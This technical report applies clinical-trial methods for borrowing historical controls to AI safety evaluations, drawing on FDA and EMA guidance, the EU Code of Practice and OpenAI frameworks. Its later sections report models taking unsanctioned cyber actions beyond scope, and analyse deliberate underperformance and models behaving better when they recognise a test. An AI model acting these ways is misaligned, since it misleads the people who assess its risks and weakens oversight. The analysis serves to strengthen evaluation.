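| A drug for multiple sclerosis in children | Earlier studies of the comparison drug | The relapse rate in the control group | Prespecified analysis; proposed |

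REBYOTA, a product made from donated gut microbes, is the strongest precedent in the draft because the disease is not rare and the borrowed data entered the primary analysis of a randomised, double-blind trial. The infection it prevents is a common cause of diarrhoea linked to antibiotics. REBYOTA is only an indirect precedent for historical controls, because the earlier trial tested the same product against its own placebo group. Sponsors who borrow a placebo rate from trials of other drugs have no such comparison.

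For the two diabetes drugs, reviewers acknowledged that the disease progresses differently in children and adults, but concluded that the underlying biology is similar enough to justify borrowing. The sponsor built models from the earlier studies and combined them with the children's own measurements at the start of the trial to predict how they would respond, rather than simply transferring the adult averages.

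The multiple sclerosis proposal is closest to the subject of the earlier sections. It is a non-inferiority trial in children, which tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. It would supplement the randomised control group with earlier patients who took the existing drug. Many of these patients were adults, so the designers modelled how the yearly relapse rate changes with age. If the model overestimated children's relapse rate on the existing drug, the new drug would look better than it is, and could pass even if it were worse by more than the margin. If the model underestimated that rate, an adequate drug could fail.

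FDA lists platform trials such as GBM AGILE alongside this proposal, because their nonconcurrent controls serve the same purpose.

### Europe and the international guidelines

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has no comparable guidance yet. Bayesian methods are already well established in the early phases of drug development and as supportive evidence, but EMA's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper on the use of Bayesian methods* (2026) acknowledges that it is unclear when regulators can accept them in confirmatory trials, which are meant to establish that a drug works. The agency plans to publish a draft reflection paper in September 2027 and the final version in June 2028.

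The concept paper lists questions that FDA's draft already answers, at least provisionally, including what should count as success, how to measure the prior's share of the information, and what to do about the loss of type I error control. EMA also plans to consider tipping-point analyses and the double counting of patients in meta-analyses after approval. If a trial's published result already includes data from an earlier trial, a meta-analysis that combines both will count the earlier patients twice.

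van de Ven, in *Perspectives on Bayesian statistics in regulatory decision making*, a talk given shortly before an EMA workshop in June 2025, raised some practical difficulties. Regulators have to keep the severity of testing consistent between drugs that borrowed and drugs that didn't. They must decide which estimate of the effect to print in the official product information, given that borrowing may have biased it. Assessors also need more time to review such trials and explain them to clinical colleagues. The workshop brought together regulators, companies, academics and patients, but EMA's *Report on Workshop on the use of Bayesian statistics in clinical development* states that its contents are neither the agency's official position nor a consensus.

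EMA has a separate project on trials with no randomised control group. Its *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper on the Use of External Controls* (2026) was adopted in May, and the agency expects a final text by the second quarter of 2027. The concept paper excludes designs in which external data supplement randomised controls, as a fundamentally different situation, and leaves them to other documents still in preparation. Pocock made the same distinction between replacing a control group and adding to it in 1976.

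Guidelines have somewhat more legal force in Europe than in the United States. According to slides from the EMA (2025) workshop, applicants "shall also take into account the scientific guidelines" when they assemble an application. A company must therefore consider a guideline and, presumably, explain any departure from it.

Both agencies also adopt guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the drug industry agree on common standards. Three of these guidelines apply to borrowing. The oldest, E9 from 1998, allows Bayesian methods if the reasons for using them are clear and the conclusions are robust enough. E11A, final since 2024, covers paediatric extrapolation, which uses evidence from adults or other children to support a drug's use in a new group of children. Extrapolation requires assuming that the disease and the response to treatment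 are similar enough in the two groups. FDA's draft applies the same idea, allowing sponsors to consider an informative prior built from adult trials once some extrapolation is justified.

The third, E20, is still a draft. ICH endorsed the draft, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), for public consultation in June 2025, and the comments then went to the working group that will revise it. Berry Consultants objected that the text treats Bayesian methods and borrowing as the same thing. Most Bayesian trials borrow little or nothing, and some borrowing methods aren't Bayesian, so the firm wants a separate guideline on borrowing. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies also complained that they would have to justify an adaptive design more thoroughly than a conventional one.

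### Medical devices

FDA's January draft guidance comes from its centres for drugs and for biological products. The device centre has its own guidance on Bayesian methods and has not adopted the new draft. According to a law firm's analysis, *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, the device centre has historically been more open to Bayesian designs, but in some recent cases it has been more comfortable with designs that sponsors can also justify by type I error control. The drug and biologics centres, which came to these methods later, now appear readier to decide on a posterior probability alone.

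The centres also differ on discounting. Viele says device reviewers often prefer static weights because a new version of a device usually changes only a few features of the previous one, so they expect little conflict between old and new data. He adds that such agreement is not guaranteed. Static weights suit small changes but are most harmful when a change that looked small has a large effect.

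## What could be borrowed from earlier AI models

A new version of a medical device is probably the closest clinical parallel to a new AI model, because in both cases someone has already tested the predecessor. Testers could reuse two kinds of data from those tests. Results from people who worked without the model correspond directly to historical controls. The earlier model's results, such as how often it failed a safety test, are more like a treatment effect, and borrowing them requires stronger assumptions.

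### Borrowing the comparison group

Some AI tests measure how much a model helps people. In a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory work with either AI help or only the internet. Of the 77 people with AI help, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The internet-only group was a concurrent control. If someone repeats the trial with a newer model, those 76 people become historical controls, and the clinical borrowing methods apply to them unchanged.

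Pocock's formula gives a rough estimate of how many fewer internet-only participants the new trial would need. Suppose it has 100 participants in total. If drift is typically 2.5 percentage points, the 76 earlier participants count as about 43 concurrent controls, and the new trial needs 29 internet-only participants instead of 50. If drift is typically 5 points, they count as about 19, and the trial needs 41. A single earlier trial isn't enough to tell which drift figure is more accurate. Drift is likely, though, because search engines increasingly answer questions with AI-written text, and novices have had more practice with AI tools.

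Borrowing the wrong control rate has different consequences here than in a drug trial. If the internet-only success rate has risen, borrowing the old rate makes the new model look more helpful than it is. This error would favour the sponsor in a drug trial, but in a test for dangerous assistance it makes the model look more dangerous, and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. Borrowing a control rate that is too high is the more serious error, because it can hide real help to novices.

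Some safety thresholds are defined by comparison with a group from the past. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, uses the same baseline. An internet-only group recruited today has drifted from that baseline, since its members may use tools that didn't exist in 2021, so older measurements could be better evidence than new ones.

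The 2025 framework also compares a model's effect on AI research with what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. No one can randomise people to work in 2024, so this comparison has no concurrent control. Any change since then in staff, projects or other software could look like an effect of the model.

Human baselines on a fixed set of tasks can also serve as historical controls. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, asks developers to report how a model's scores compare with human baselines where these apply. A developer can measure such a baseline once and reuse it for every later model, but a design with no new controls is the most vulnerable to drift. Keeping the tasks identical removes one source of drift, but a baseline from a few skilled volunteers may still be a poor guide to how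 other people would do.

### Borrowing the earlier model's own results

When FDA lets a sponsor use adult results in a children's trial, the same drug is being tested in different patients. An AI tester who borrows an earlier model's failure rate can reuse the tasks, but the product has changed. The tester has to assume that the changes to the model left its failure rate nearly the same, which is what the new test is meant to check.

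A tester can still use the same families of priors. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) applies them to treatment effects instead of control rates. It runs the commensurate prior with five priors on the parameter that controls borrowing, some favouring strong borrowing and others weak. A tester with one earlier model would have to choose among such priors with almost no data to guide the choice. A commensurate prior at least lets the tester state directly how far the new failure rate might plausibly be from the old one.

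A developer that has kept an earlier model can run it again under today's conditions, whereas trialists can't go back and treat past patients again. Suppose an earlier model failed 30 of 1,000 test runs last year, and fails 60 of 1,000 when it is rerun with new prompts and a new scoring program. The model hasn't changed, so the rise from 3% to 6% comes from the new prompts, the new scoring program or chance. If a new model fails 40 of 1,000 runs on the new test, it looks worse than the earlier model when compared with last year's result, but better when compared with the rerun.

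The earlier model then becomes a concurrent control. This removes drift in the measurement, but not the difference between the models. The comparison between them is fair, but how much the earlier model's runs can count as evidence about the new model still depends on how similar the two are.

Borrowing is most useful when tests are expensive. If a test is automated and cheap, a tester who needs 1,000 more runs can usually pay for them. Human trials and tests by outside experts are harder to repeat for every model, but they also have the fewest earlier results for estimating drift.

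### When two test results are comparable

In the table, we translate the conditions that regulators set for historical controls into AI terms. This translation is our own, not a published standard.

| What should match | A change that would break the match | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | The tasks have leaked into the new model's training data | The new model may recall answers that the old one had to work out |
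| Prompting | Testers spend weeks improving prompts for the new model only | The old score understates what the old model could do |
| Tools and computing | The new model can run code, or has more computing time for each answer | The scores compare the equipment as well as the models |
| Scoring | The new test gives partial credit, or uses a different grader | The same answer can count as a failure in one test and a success in the other |
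| Safeguards | Testers leave filters on for one model and switch them off for the other | The difference may come from the filters |

The EU Code supports several of these rows. It lists additional training, access to more tools, and more computing at the time of use as ways a model can change materially. It also treats variants with different tools or safeguards as different versions of a model, and gives keeping test data out of training as an example of sound evaluation.

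The usefulness of an earlier result depends on which tasks were tested as well as the number of runs. A thousand runs on 20 tasks measure performance on those tasks precisely, but if the new test uses different tasks, they provide far less information than 1,000 independent runs would.

A model's score can change when only the measurement method changes. One source of variation is the harness, the software that presents the tasks and handles the model's replies. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark with one harness and 97% with another that helps it keep track of its earlier work. If drift were typically as large as this 37-point difference, and the score is treated as a simple success rate, any number of earlier runs would be worth fewer than two new ones under Pocock's limit of v/d².

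Changes in technique are also likely to push scores upward. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because better techniques may reveal more later. Old capability scores are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. A prior that treats upward and downward drift as equally likely would not account for this, much as it does not account for steady improvements in medical care.

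### What researchers have tried

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, used results from an older version of a model as a prior for a newer one. They simulated the models so that they would know the true success rates. Each of the eight original models had its own chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly, and the models' average success rates ranged from 30% to 75%. To imitate an update, they made small random changes to the distribution that each model's success rates came from. The ranking of the eight models changed in about 86% of 50,000 repetitions of this process.

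Hariri and colleagues tried to recover the true ranking of the updated models from a small number of runs through the 30 questions. They added between 1 and 16 runs of each original model and gave each old run the same weight as a new one. This improved the ranking when the updated models had very few runs of their own. But with a prior as large as 16 runs, the old results still had too much influence as new runs accumulated, and they made the ranking worse.

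Under the simulation's settings, an update typically moved a model's average success rate by about 6 percentage points, and one run through the 30 questions measures that average with a standard error of about 8 points. Pocock's limit then implies that the old runs, however many there are, can be worth no more than about two new ones. Counting 16 old runs in full gives them about eight times that weight. A MAP or commensurate prior with a suitable allowance for drift would have imposed the limit automatically.

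Hariri and colleagues leave it to later work to develop guidelines on how many old runs to use. Their simulation also makes borrowing look better than a safety test would, because it measures only the ranking. If every update raised the failure rate by 10 percentage points, the ranking could stay the same while every borrowed failure rate was wrong.

Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, borrowed from results on other benchmarks instead of from earlier versions. They entered a competition in which a program sees at most 31 results for an AI system on a benchmark and predicts how the system will do on the remaining items. Their program starts from a beta prior with mean *m* that is worth two results. After *s* successes in *n* results, the predicted success rate is

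(2m + s) / (2 + n)

The mean, *m*, came from about 17.7 million public responses, weighted so that every benchmark counted equally. If the data included enough results for the same model on other benchmarks, *m* was that model's average. Otherwise it was the average over all models, which was close to 0.5. Results from different harnesses or reasoning settings counted as separate evidence, even when the model's name was the same. After 31 new results, the prior has 2/33, or 6%, of the weight.

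Ergun and colleagues tested other settings on 79 pairs of an AI system and a benchmark. The last column of the table shows the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, averaged over stages with 0 to 31 new results. A lower score is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

| Mean of the prior | Results the prior is worth | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
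| From public results | 0.5 | 0.2082 |
| From public results | 1 | 0.2024 |
| From public results | 2 | 0.2003 |
| From public results | 8 | 0.2094 |
| From public results | 32 | 0.2288 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 2 | 0.1996 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 2 | 0.2420 |

Millions of earlier responses worked best when together they were given the weight of only two responses, and even then they worked no better than a fixed guess of 0.5. The program therefore succeeded because of the new results and a prior weak enough for those results to outweigh. In the competition, its single run scored 0.188, about 25% better than always predicting 50%.

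This is weak evidence against borrowing across model versions. For 46 of the 79 combinations, the program had no usable average for the specific model and used the general average instead, so the test could not show much benefit from knowing the model. A close predecessor's results on the same benchmark might be much more informative than results on unrelated benchmarks. Ergun and colleagues also tuned their method on these 79 combinations, and they describe the results as exploratory.

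Squared error is also a poor measure for rare failures. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 runs and testers see no failures in 31. A prior with a mean of 0.5 and the weight of two results gives a predicted failure rate of 1/33, or 3%, which is 30 times too high. This error adds less than 0.001 to the squared error, but it could determine whether a developer releases the model.

### A precedent in software reliability

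Neither Hariri and colleagues nor Ergun and colleagues used a power, commensurate or robust mixture prior. Such priors have been useful outside medicine. For example, *Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction* (2025) uses a spike-and-slab commensurate prior to forecast football results. The nearest precedent for a new AI model is in conventional software, where engineers often replace a system that has a long operating record.

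*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states a few beliefs about the failure rate instead of choosing a complete prior. The assessor then reports the least favourable result from all the priors consistent with those beliefs. The paper cites work from 2020 that applied this method to a system replacing an older one, where the evidence suggested that the new system was "no worse". *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 2018 paper that used the operating record of earlier similar systems to support claims that software has no faults.

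To illustrate the method, suppose we know that the old system failed in at most 1% of runs, and we are 90% confident that the new one is no worse. We want to show that the new system fails in at most 2% of runs, and it completes 100 runs without a failure.

1. The least favourable prior puts the 90% on a failure rate of exactly 1%, the highest rate consistent with "no worse".
2. It puts the other 10% just above 2%, where the claim is false but the clean record is as likely as possible.
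3. The probability of 100 clean runs is 0.99^100, or 0.366, at the lower rate and 0.98^100, or 0.133, at the higher one.
4. The probability that the claim is true is therefore 0.9 × 0.366 / (0.9 × 0.366 + 0.1 × 0.133), or 96%.

With a uniform prior and no information about the old system, the same 100 runs would give 87%. If we were only 50% confident that the new system was no worse, the conservative answer would be 73%. So the old record helps only if there is good evidence that the new system is no worse, which the method can't provide. For an AI model with new capabilities, 90% confidence may be hard to justify before testing.

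### The European test for "similarly safe or safer"

The EU Code's safety and security chapter has a formal rule for relying on an earlier model's assessment. The European Commission says this chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. The English text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines a "safe reference model" and sets out when another model counts as "similarly safe or safer". Providers apply both definitions to one type of risk at a time, such as cyberattacks.

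A model can serve as a safe reference if it meets three conditions.

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

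Another model then counts as similarly safe or safer under three further conditions.

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, its scores for general capabilities and for capabilities relevant to the risk are all "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. Providers may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
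3. There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think that it has risen.

A model with this status doesn't need testing by independent outside evaluators for that risk. If it has the status for every identified risk, the provider is also excused from the six-monthly updates that the Code otherwise requires for its most capable models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the provider may not have to publish summaries of its safety reports.

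The rule resembles test-then-pool, the all-or-nothing method of borrowing, because a model either has the status or doesn't. If a model scores slightly too high, its provider can't give the reference model's assessment partial weight. The resemblance is incomplete because even a model with the status needs some assessment of its own, and a provider can borrow for one risk but not another.

A more important difference is that test-then-pool compares the old and new rates of the outcome it will borrow, while the EU rule compares benchmark scores and carries over a conclusion about risk. The benchmarks are easy to run, but the conclusion may rest on much more demanding tests. The rule works only if the benchmarks track the risk. Capability benchmarks don't measure a change in behaviour, such as a greater tendency to deceive users, so the rule depends on someone already knowing about the change.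 A model that deliberately underperforms in tests would also pass this comparison more easily, although the Code requires providers to reduce the risk of such underperformance when they run full evaluations.

A small benchmark can also fail to show that a new model is more capable than the reference model. Suppose scores are near 50%, the new model's true success rate is 5 points higher, and the two models' errors are independent. The new model would score no higher in about a quarter of comparisons on a benchmark of 100 questions, but in only about 1% with 1,000 questions. Strict comparison, with no allowance for chance, also penalises a model that is only as capable as the reference. On four independent benchmarks, that model would have about a 6% probability of never scoring higher.

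The Code gives no number for a "negligible" margin of error. It does tell providers to allow for measurement error and missing information with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", so uncertainty is supposed to count against the new model. In test-then-pool, by contrast, a noisy comparison makes it easier to borrow. The Code's principle suits safety decisions better, but two providers could still choose very different margins.

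The definition of a reference model seems to prevent a long chain of small increases. If each model could serve as the reference for the next, ten successive increases of 1 point would add up to 10 points without a new full assessment. A model released under the chapter has to complete the full assessment before it can become a reference. However, models released before July 2025 qualify without that assessment if they meet the other two conditions.

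A reference model can later lose its status, for example if new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The provider then has six months to find another reference for any model that relied on it, or to complete the work it had skipped for that model. Under another part of the Code, a serious incident involving a similar model may also be a reason for a provider to update the assessment of its own model.

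The rule is more useful for smaller models released alongside a flagship than for the next flagship. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the Code, gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it may be able to rely on the Opus assessment. The next flagship usually scores higher than the last one, so it would fail the benchmark condition and the company could not borrow any evidence for it.

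### Reassessment after a change

The Code also covers changes to a model already on the market. Providers don't have to duplicate parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". They must update their report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined. Possible grounds include changes in the model's capabilities or use, and better test methods that show the original assessment is inaccurate. If providers change the model deliberately, they must finish the update and the underlying risk assessment before releasing the change.

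This lets a provider keep one part of an assessment and redo another, but each part still either stands or needs new work. The Code doesn't specify how much weight an old result should have after a small change. A borrowing rule could give the old result partial weight and require enough new runs to make up the difference.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company needs "scalable evaluations" that can keep up with frequent releases, and periodic deeper investigations to check those evaluations. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, also from OpenAI, says advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, describes the scalable evaluations as cheap and the deeper investigations as less frequent, rigorous "Deep Dives".

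According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covered models undergo scalable evaluations before deployment. These compare the new model's scores with thresholds set in advance, and some can show that the model has not reached a new level of risk. OpenAI also considers expert testing, expensive evaluations by third parties, and "insights from other deployed models", and then makes an overall judgement.

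The company runs the scalable evaluations on the new model, so they involve no pooling. But between deeper investigations, it relies on earlier evidence that the scores still track the risk. This relationship can drift too. If a new model gets the same score as its predecessor but is better at long and difficult tasks, these evaluations may not reveal the improvement. Earlier evidence can receive partial weight in an overall judgement, which is more flexible than all-or-nothing pooling, but the framework doesn't express that weight as a number. An outside reviewer therefore can't calculate how much of the conclusion came from earlier models. FDA asks drug sponsors to make this kind of calculation using the effective sample size.

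OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the flagship model, Sol, and the cheaper models, Terra and Luna, as "High" for both cyber risk and biological and chemical risk. Carrying over a flagship's risk level to a smaller model is fairly safe, because the likely error is too many safeguards. Applying an earlier model's low risk level to a more capable successor would be more dangerous, and would need much stronger evidence that the two behave alike.

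## Designing and testing a borrowing rule for a new AI model

Neither the EU Code nor OpenAI's frameworks give a number for how much an earlier model's results should count, but the clinical trial methods can supply one. The protocol below is our adaptation of those methods to AI tests, not an established standard. The calculations in this section are ours unless we name a source.

### A protocol adapted from clinical trials

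The tester writes down the first six steps before the new model's first run.

1. Define a failure, and fix the tasks, prompts, tools, scoring and safeguards.
2. List every earlier model that anyone has tested on this measure, and give a reason for each exclusion.
3. Plan to rerun the latest earlier model alongside the new one.
4. Cap the effective sample size (ESS) of the old results, for example at one old run for each fresh run.
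5. Set a minimum number of fresh runs that doesn't depend on the prior.
6. Simulate the rule for new models that are worse than the old one, and record how often they pass.
7. After the test, report the conclusion at every weight from no borrowing to full pooling.

The definition in step 1 has to specify what counts as one observation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber security task 122 times with several models. It catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, all in 10 of the runs. With each run as one observation, the failure rate is 8%. Dividing actions by runs would give 16%, but the binomial model behind these priors would not apply, because actions in the same run are not independent.

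A single sentence in the prompt can change a result as much as a new model does. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's tests of a recent OpenAI model in simulated cyber security exercises. Across 10 of the scenarios, GPT-6 Astra acted against targets outside the exercise in 26 of 50 runs. When the testers added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. A tester who borrowed the first result for a test that used the second prompt would start from a rate of 52% instead of 8%.

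Step 2 guards against the selection that Chiam and colleagues simulated in trials, but even a complete list of earlier models covers only the kinds of failure that testers already know about. AISI built its test from incidents involving earlier models and considers such incidents a valuable guide. In a passage quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), it also says that a full assessment requires spotting failures that no earlier model has shown. Borrowing old results, at any weight, cannot help testers find those failures.

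The rerun in step 3 checks whether the measurement has drifted. If the earlier model rarely fails, the rerun should include some tasks it used to fail about half the time. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% will usually complete 100 runs without a failure whether or not the scoring has changed, but a change from 50% to 70% on harder tasks would be easy to see. A small rerun can't show that the old and new models are equally good. In simulations by Hariri and colleagues, two models with true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% each needed about 199 passes through 30 questions before the ranking was right 95% of the time.

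The cap in step 4 limits how far a wrong prior can move the answer. If the cap is one old run for each fresh run, the old results never have more than half the weight.

Step 5 matters most when testers use the results to decide when to stop. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, an open-source tool that it presents as a way to direct computing to the evaluations that need it. If a tester stops as soon as the estimate is precise enough, and counts borrowed runs towards that precision, a large old data set could end the test before the tester has run the new model at all.

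### Two old failures and a hundred clean runs

Rare failures are the hardest case for these rules. In our example, an earlier model failed 2 times in 2,000 runs, and the new model has completed 100 runs without a failure. The tester will claim that the new model's failure rate is at most 0.5% if the posterior probability of a higher rate is below 5%. We first try a robust mixture with a *w* of 0.5 and no cap.

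1. Updating Beta(1, 1) with the old results gives a historical component of Beta(3, 1999), which has a mean of 0.15%.
2. This component gives 100 clean runs a probability of 0.864. With Beta(1, 1) as the vague component, all 101 possible results are equally likely, so the clean record has a probability of 0.0099.
3. The historical weight rises from 0.5 to 0.864/(0.864 + 0.0099), or 0.99.
4. The probability that the rate exceeds 0.5% is 0.18% under the historical component and 60% under the vague one. The weighted average is about 0.9%.

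The new model passes easily, but mainly because the vague component fits the data so poorly. Beta(1, 1) has a mean failure rate of 50%, and a model that fails half its runs would almost never produce 100 clean ones. The clean record is therefore strong evidence against the vague component, which shifts weight to the historical component.

A more realistic alternative is Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1% and carries as much information as 100 runs. It gives the clean record a probability of 0.497, so the historical weight rises only to 0.63. The probability that the failure rate exceeds 0.5% is then about 14%, and the model doesn't pass. Both analyses use the same runs and the same *w*. Ratta and colleagues recommend choosing *w* and the vague component together. When failures are rare, a conventional choice of both can determine the result.

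The two components also differ in how they respond to bad news.

| Failures in 100 fresh runs | Historical weight with Beta(1, 1) | Historical weight with Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Two failures in 100 runs is 20 times the old rate, yet with Beta(1, 1) the historical component still has more than half the weight.

On their own, 100 fresh runs provide little protection against missing a higher failure rate. A model with a true failure rate of 1%, ten times the old rate, would still complete all 100 without a failure 37% of the time (0.99^100). To reduce that chance to 5%, the tester needs 299 runs. These figures don't depend on the prior, so the protocol sets the minimum number of fresh runs separately.

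### What the cap costs and saves

To apply the last step of the protocol, we can replace the mixture with a fixed power prior, starting from Beta(1, 1), and vary how many runs the old record counts for.

| Old runs counted | Probability that the new failure rate exceeds 0.5%, after 100 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 100 | 41% |
| 500 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% |

The tipping point is about 770 old runs, or 39% of the full record. A reviewer can then ask whether the two models are similar enough to justify that weight. With a cap of one old run per fresh run, the result after 100 runs is 41%, so the claim fails.

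Even with the cap, a tester who keeps going needs about 370 clean runs to pass, nearly 40% fewer than the 597 needed without borrowing. The next table applies step 6 to three designs. In each, the model doesn't pass if it fails even once.

| True failure rate of the new model | Passes with 100 runs, uncapped mixture with Beta(1, 1) | Passes with 370 runs, capped borrowing | Passes with 597 runs, no borrowing |
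|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as before | 90% | 69% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 16% | 5% |
| 1% | 37% | 2% | 0.2% |

The first row shows that, with borrowing, a new model as safe as the old one passes more often and with fewer runs. The drawback is in the second row, where even the capped rule passes a model at the limit 16% of the time. A developer and an outside reviewer could reasonably disagree about whether that rate is acceptable, but the table gives them a specific figure to discuss.

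### Successive models are not draws from one population

All these priors assume some version of exchangeability, which is doubtful for a sequence of AI models. Developers usually design each model to be more capable than the last, so the models tend to change in one direction. The models also share training data, methods and sometimes an entire base model, so five earlier models may provide much less than five independent pieces of evidence about how failure rates vary.

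For example, a developer may have tested five versions of one base model whose log-odds of failure differ with a standard deviation of 0.2. If a meta-analytic-predictive prior treated this as the variation between all models, the old results would be worth at most about 133 runs at a failure rate of 25%. But if the next model has a new base, and bases differ with a standard deviation of 1, the old results are worth fewer than 3 runs. The developer can't estimate the variation between bases from the five versions, because they all share one base.

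Borrowing is easier to defend when the models are closely related. Hariri and colleagues suggest using results from an older version of a model as a prior for a newer one, from a full model for its quantised version (which stores the same model with less numerical precision), or from a base model for a fine-tuned one. Even fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour substantially, so the tester still has to allow for drift.

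#### A jump between two OpenAI models

AISI's evaluation shows how much a failure rate can change between successive models. Souly and colleagues ran each of 100 scenarios five times, with the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block harmful cyber activity switched off. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unrequested harmful action in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. GPT-5.5 never did so, although AISI tested it on fewer scenarios.

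Five runs of 100 scenarios would make 500 runs per model, and 29.2% is exactly 146 of 500. No whole number of runs out of 500 gives 6.3%, so the total for GPT-5.6 Sol was probably a little different. Runs of the same scenario are likely to resemble each other, but even if we count each scenario as a single run, the difference of 22.9 points is more than four standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. Some runs ended before the model had finished, so the true rates may be higher.

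A jump this large is not the worst problem for a borrowing rule, because it shows up quickly in the new data. If a tester had seen 6 failures in 20 new runs of GPT-6 Astra, pooling them with 500 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol would have given an estimated failure rate of about 7%. A robust mixture with a *w* of 0.5 and a Beta(1, 1) vague component would have given 31%, close to the observed 30%.

A jump in a rare failure is much harder to detect. The rate rose by a factor of 4.6 between the two models. If the same factor applied to our earlier model's rate of 0.1%, the new rate would be 0.46%, and 100 runs would show no failures 63% of the time. In those cases, the data would seem to agree with the old record, and the mixture would give that record a weight of 0.99.

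We can also use the jump to set a discount. The two models differ by 1.8 on the log-odds scale. If that were the typical difference between a model and its successor, our 2,000 old runs would count as about 260 under the conversion from the section on commensurate priors, far fewer than the 770 needed to support the claim. After 100 clean runs, the probability that the failure rate is above 0.5% would be 23%. One observed jump is a poor basis for estimating the typical difference, but using it is better than assuming no difference.

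#### Different tests, opposite directions

OpenAI's own testing of the same two models gave the opposite result. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that an OpenAI simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester who borrowed the older model's rate would have overestimated the new model's failures in OpenAI's simulation and underestimated them in AISI's.

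Drift depends on the test as well as the pair of models, so evidence about drift on one test may not apply to another. A total can also hide increases in some kinds of failure and decreases in others. According to Socket, GPT-6 Astra had fewer serious flags overall but more flags for searching for credentials. A tester who cares about one kind of failure should borrow only results for that kind.

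Capabilities can also jump between models. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network to test hacking ability. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. A set-up error gave both Astra models more access than AISI intended, so part of the jump may come from the set-up if GPT-5.6 Sol did not start with the same access.

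This rate rose from 0% to 100% in the step to GPT-6 Astra, so someone who looked only at the next step, to GPT-6.2 Astra, would wrongly conclude that it hardly drifts. AISI's expectation was also wrong, which suggests that testers who have only expert judgement to estimate drift should allow a wide margin.

### When the new model recognises the test

Dynamic borrowing relies on the new data to show drift from earlier models. If the new model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, the data may not show that drift.

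Suppose a new model fails in 1% of ordinary runs, but recognises 90% of test runs as tests and never fails in those. Its expected failure rate in testing is 0.1%, the same as the earlier model's, so we expect 2 failures in 2,000 test runs. If that happens, the historical weight is 0.81 with a *w* of 0.5 and the more careful choice of Beta(1, 99) for the vague component. This is higher than the 0.63 after 100 clean runs. The estimated failure rate is 0.13%, about an eighth of the true 1%.

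More runs make this error worse because the false agreement looks more convincing. Rerunning the earlier model helps only if it recognises the test as often as the new model does. If a tester can estimate the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, they can roughly correct for the error by counting only the other runs. In our example, 100 clean runs would then count as about 10, and a tester would need 2,995 clean runs instead of 299 to rule out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence.

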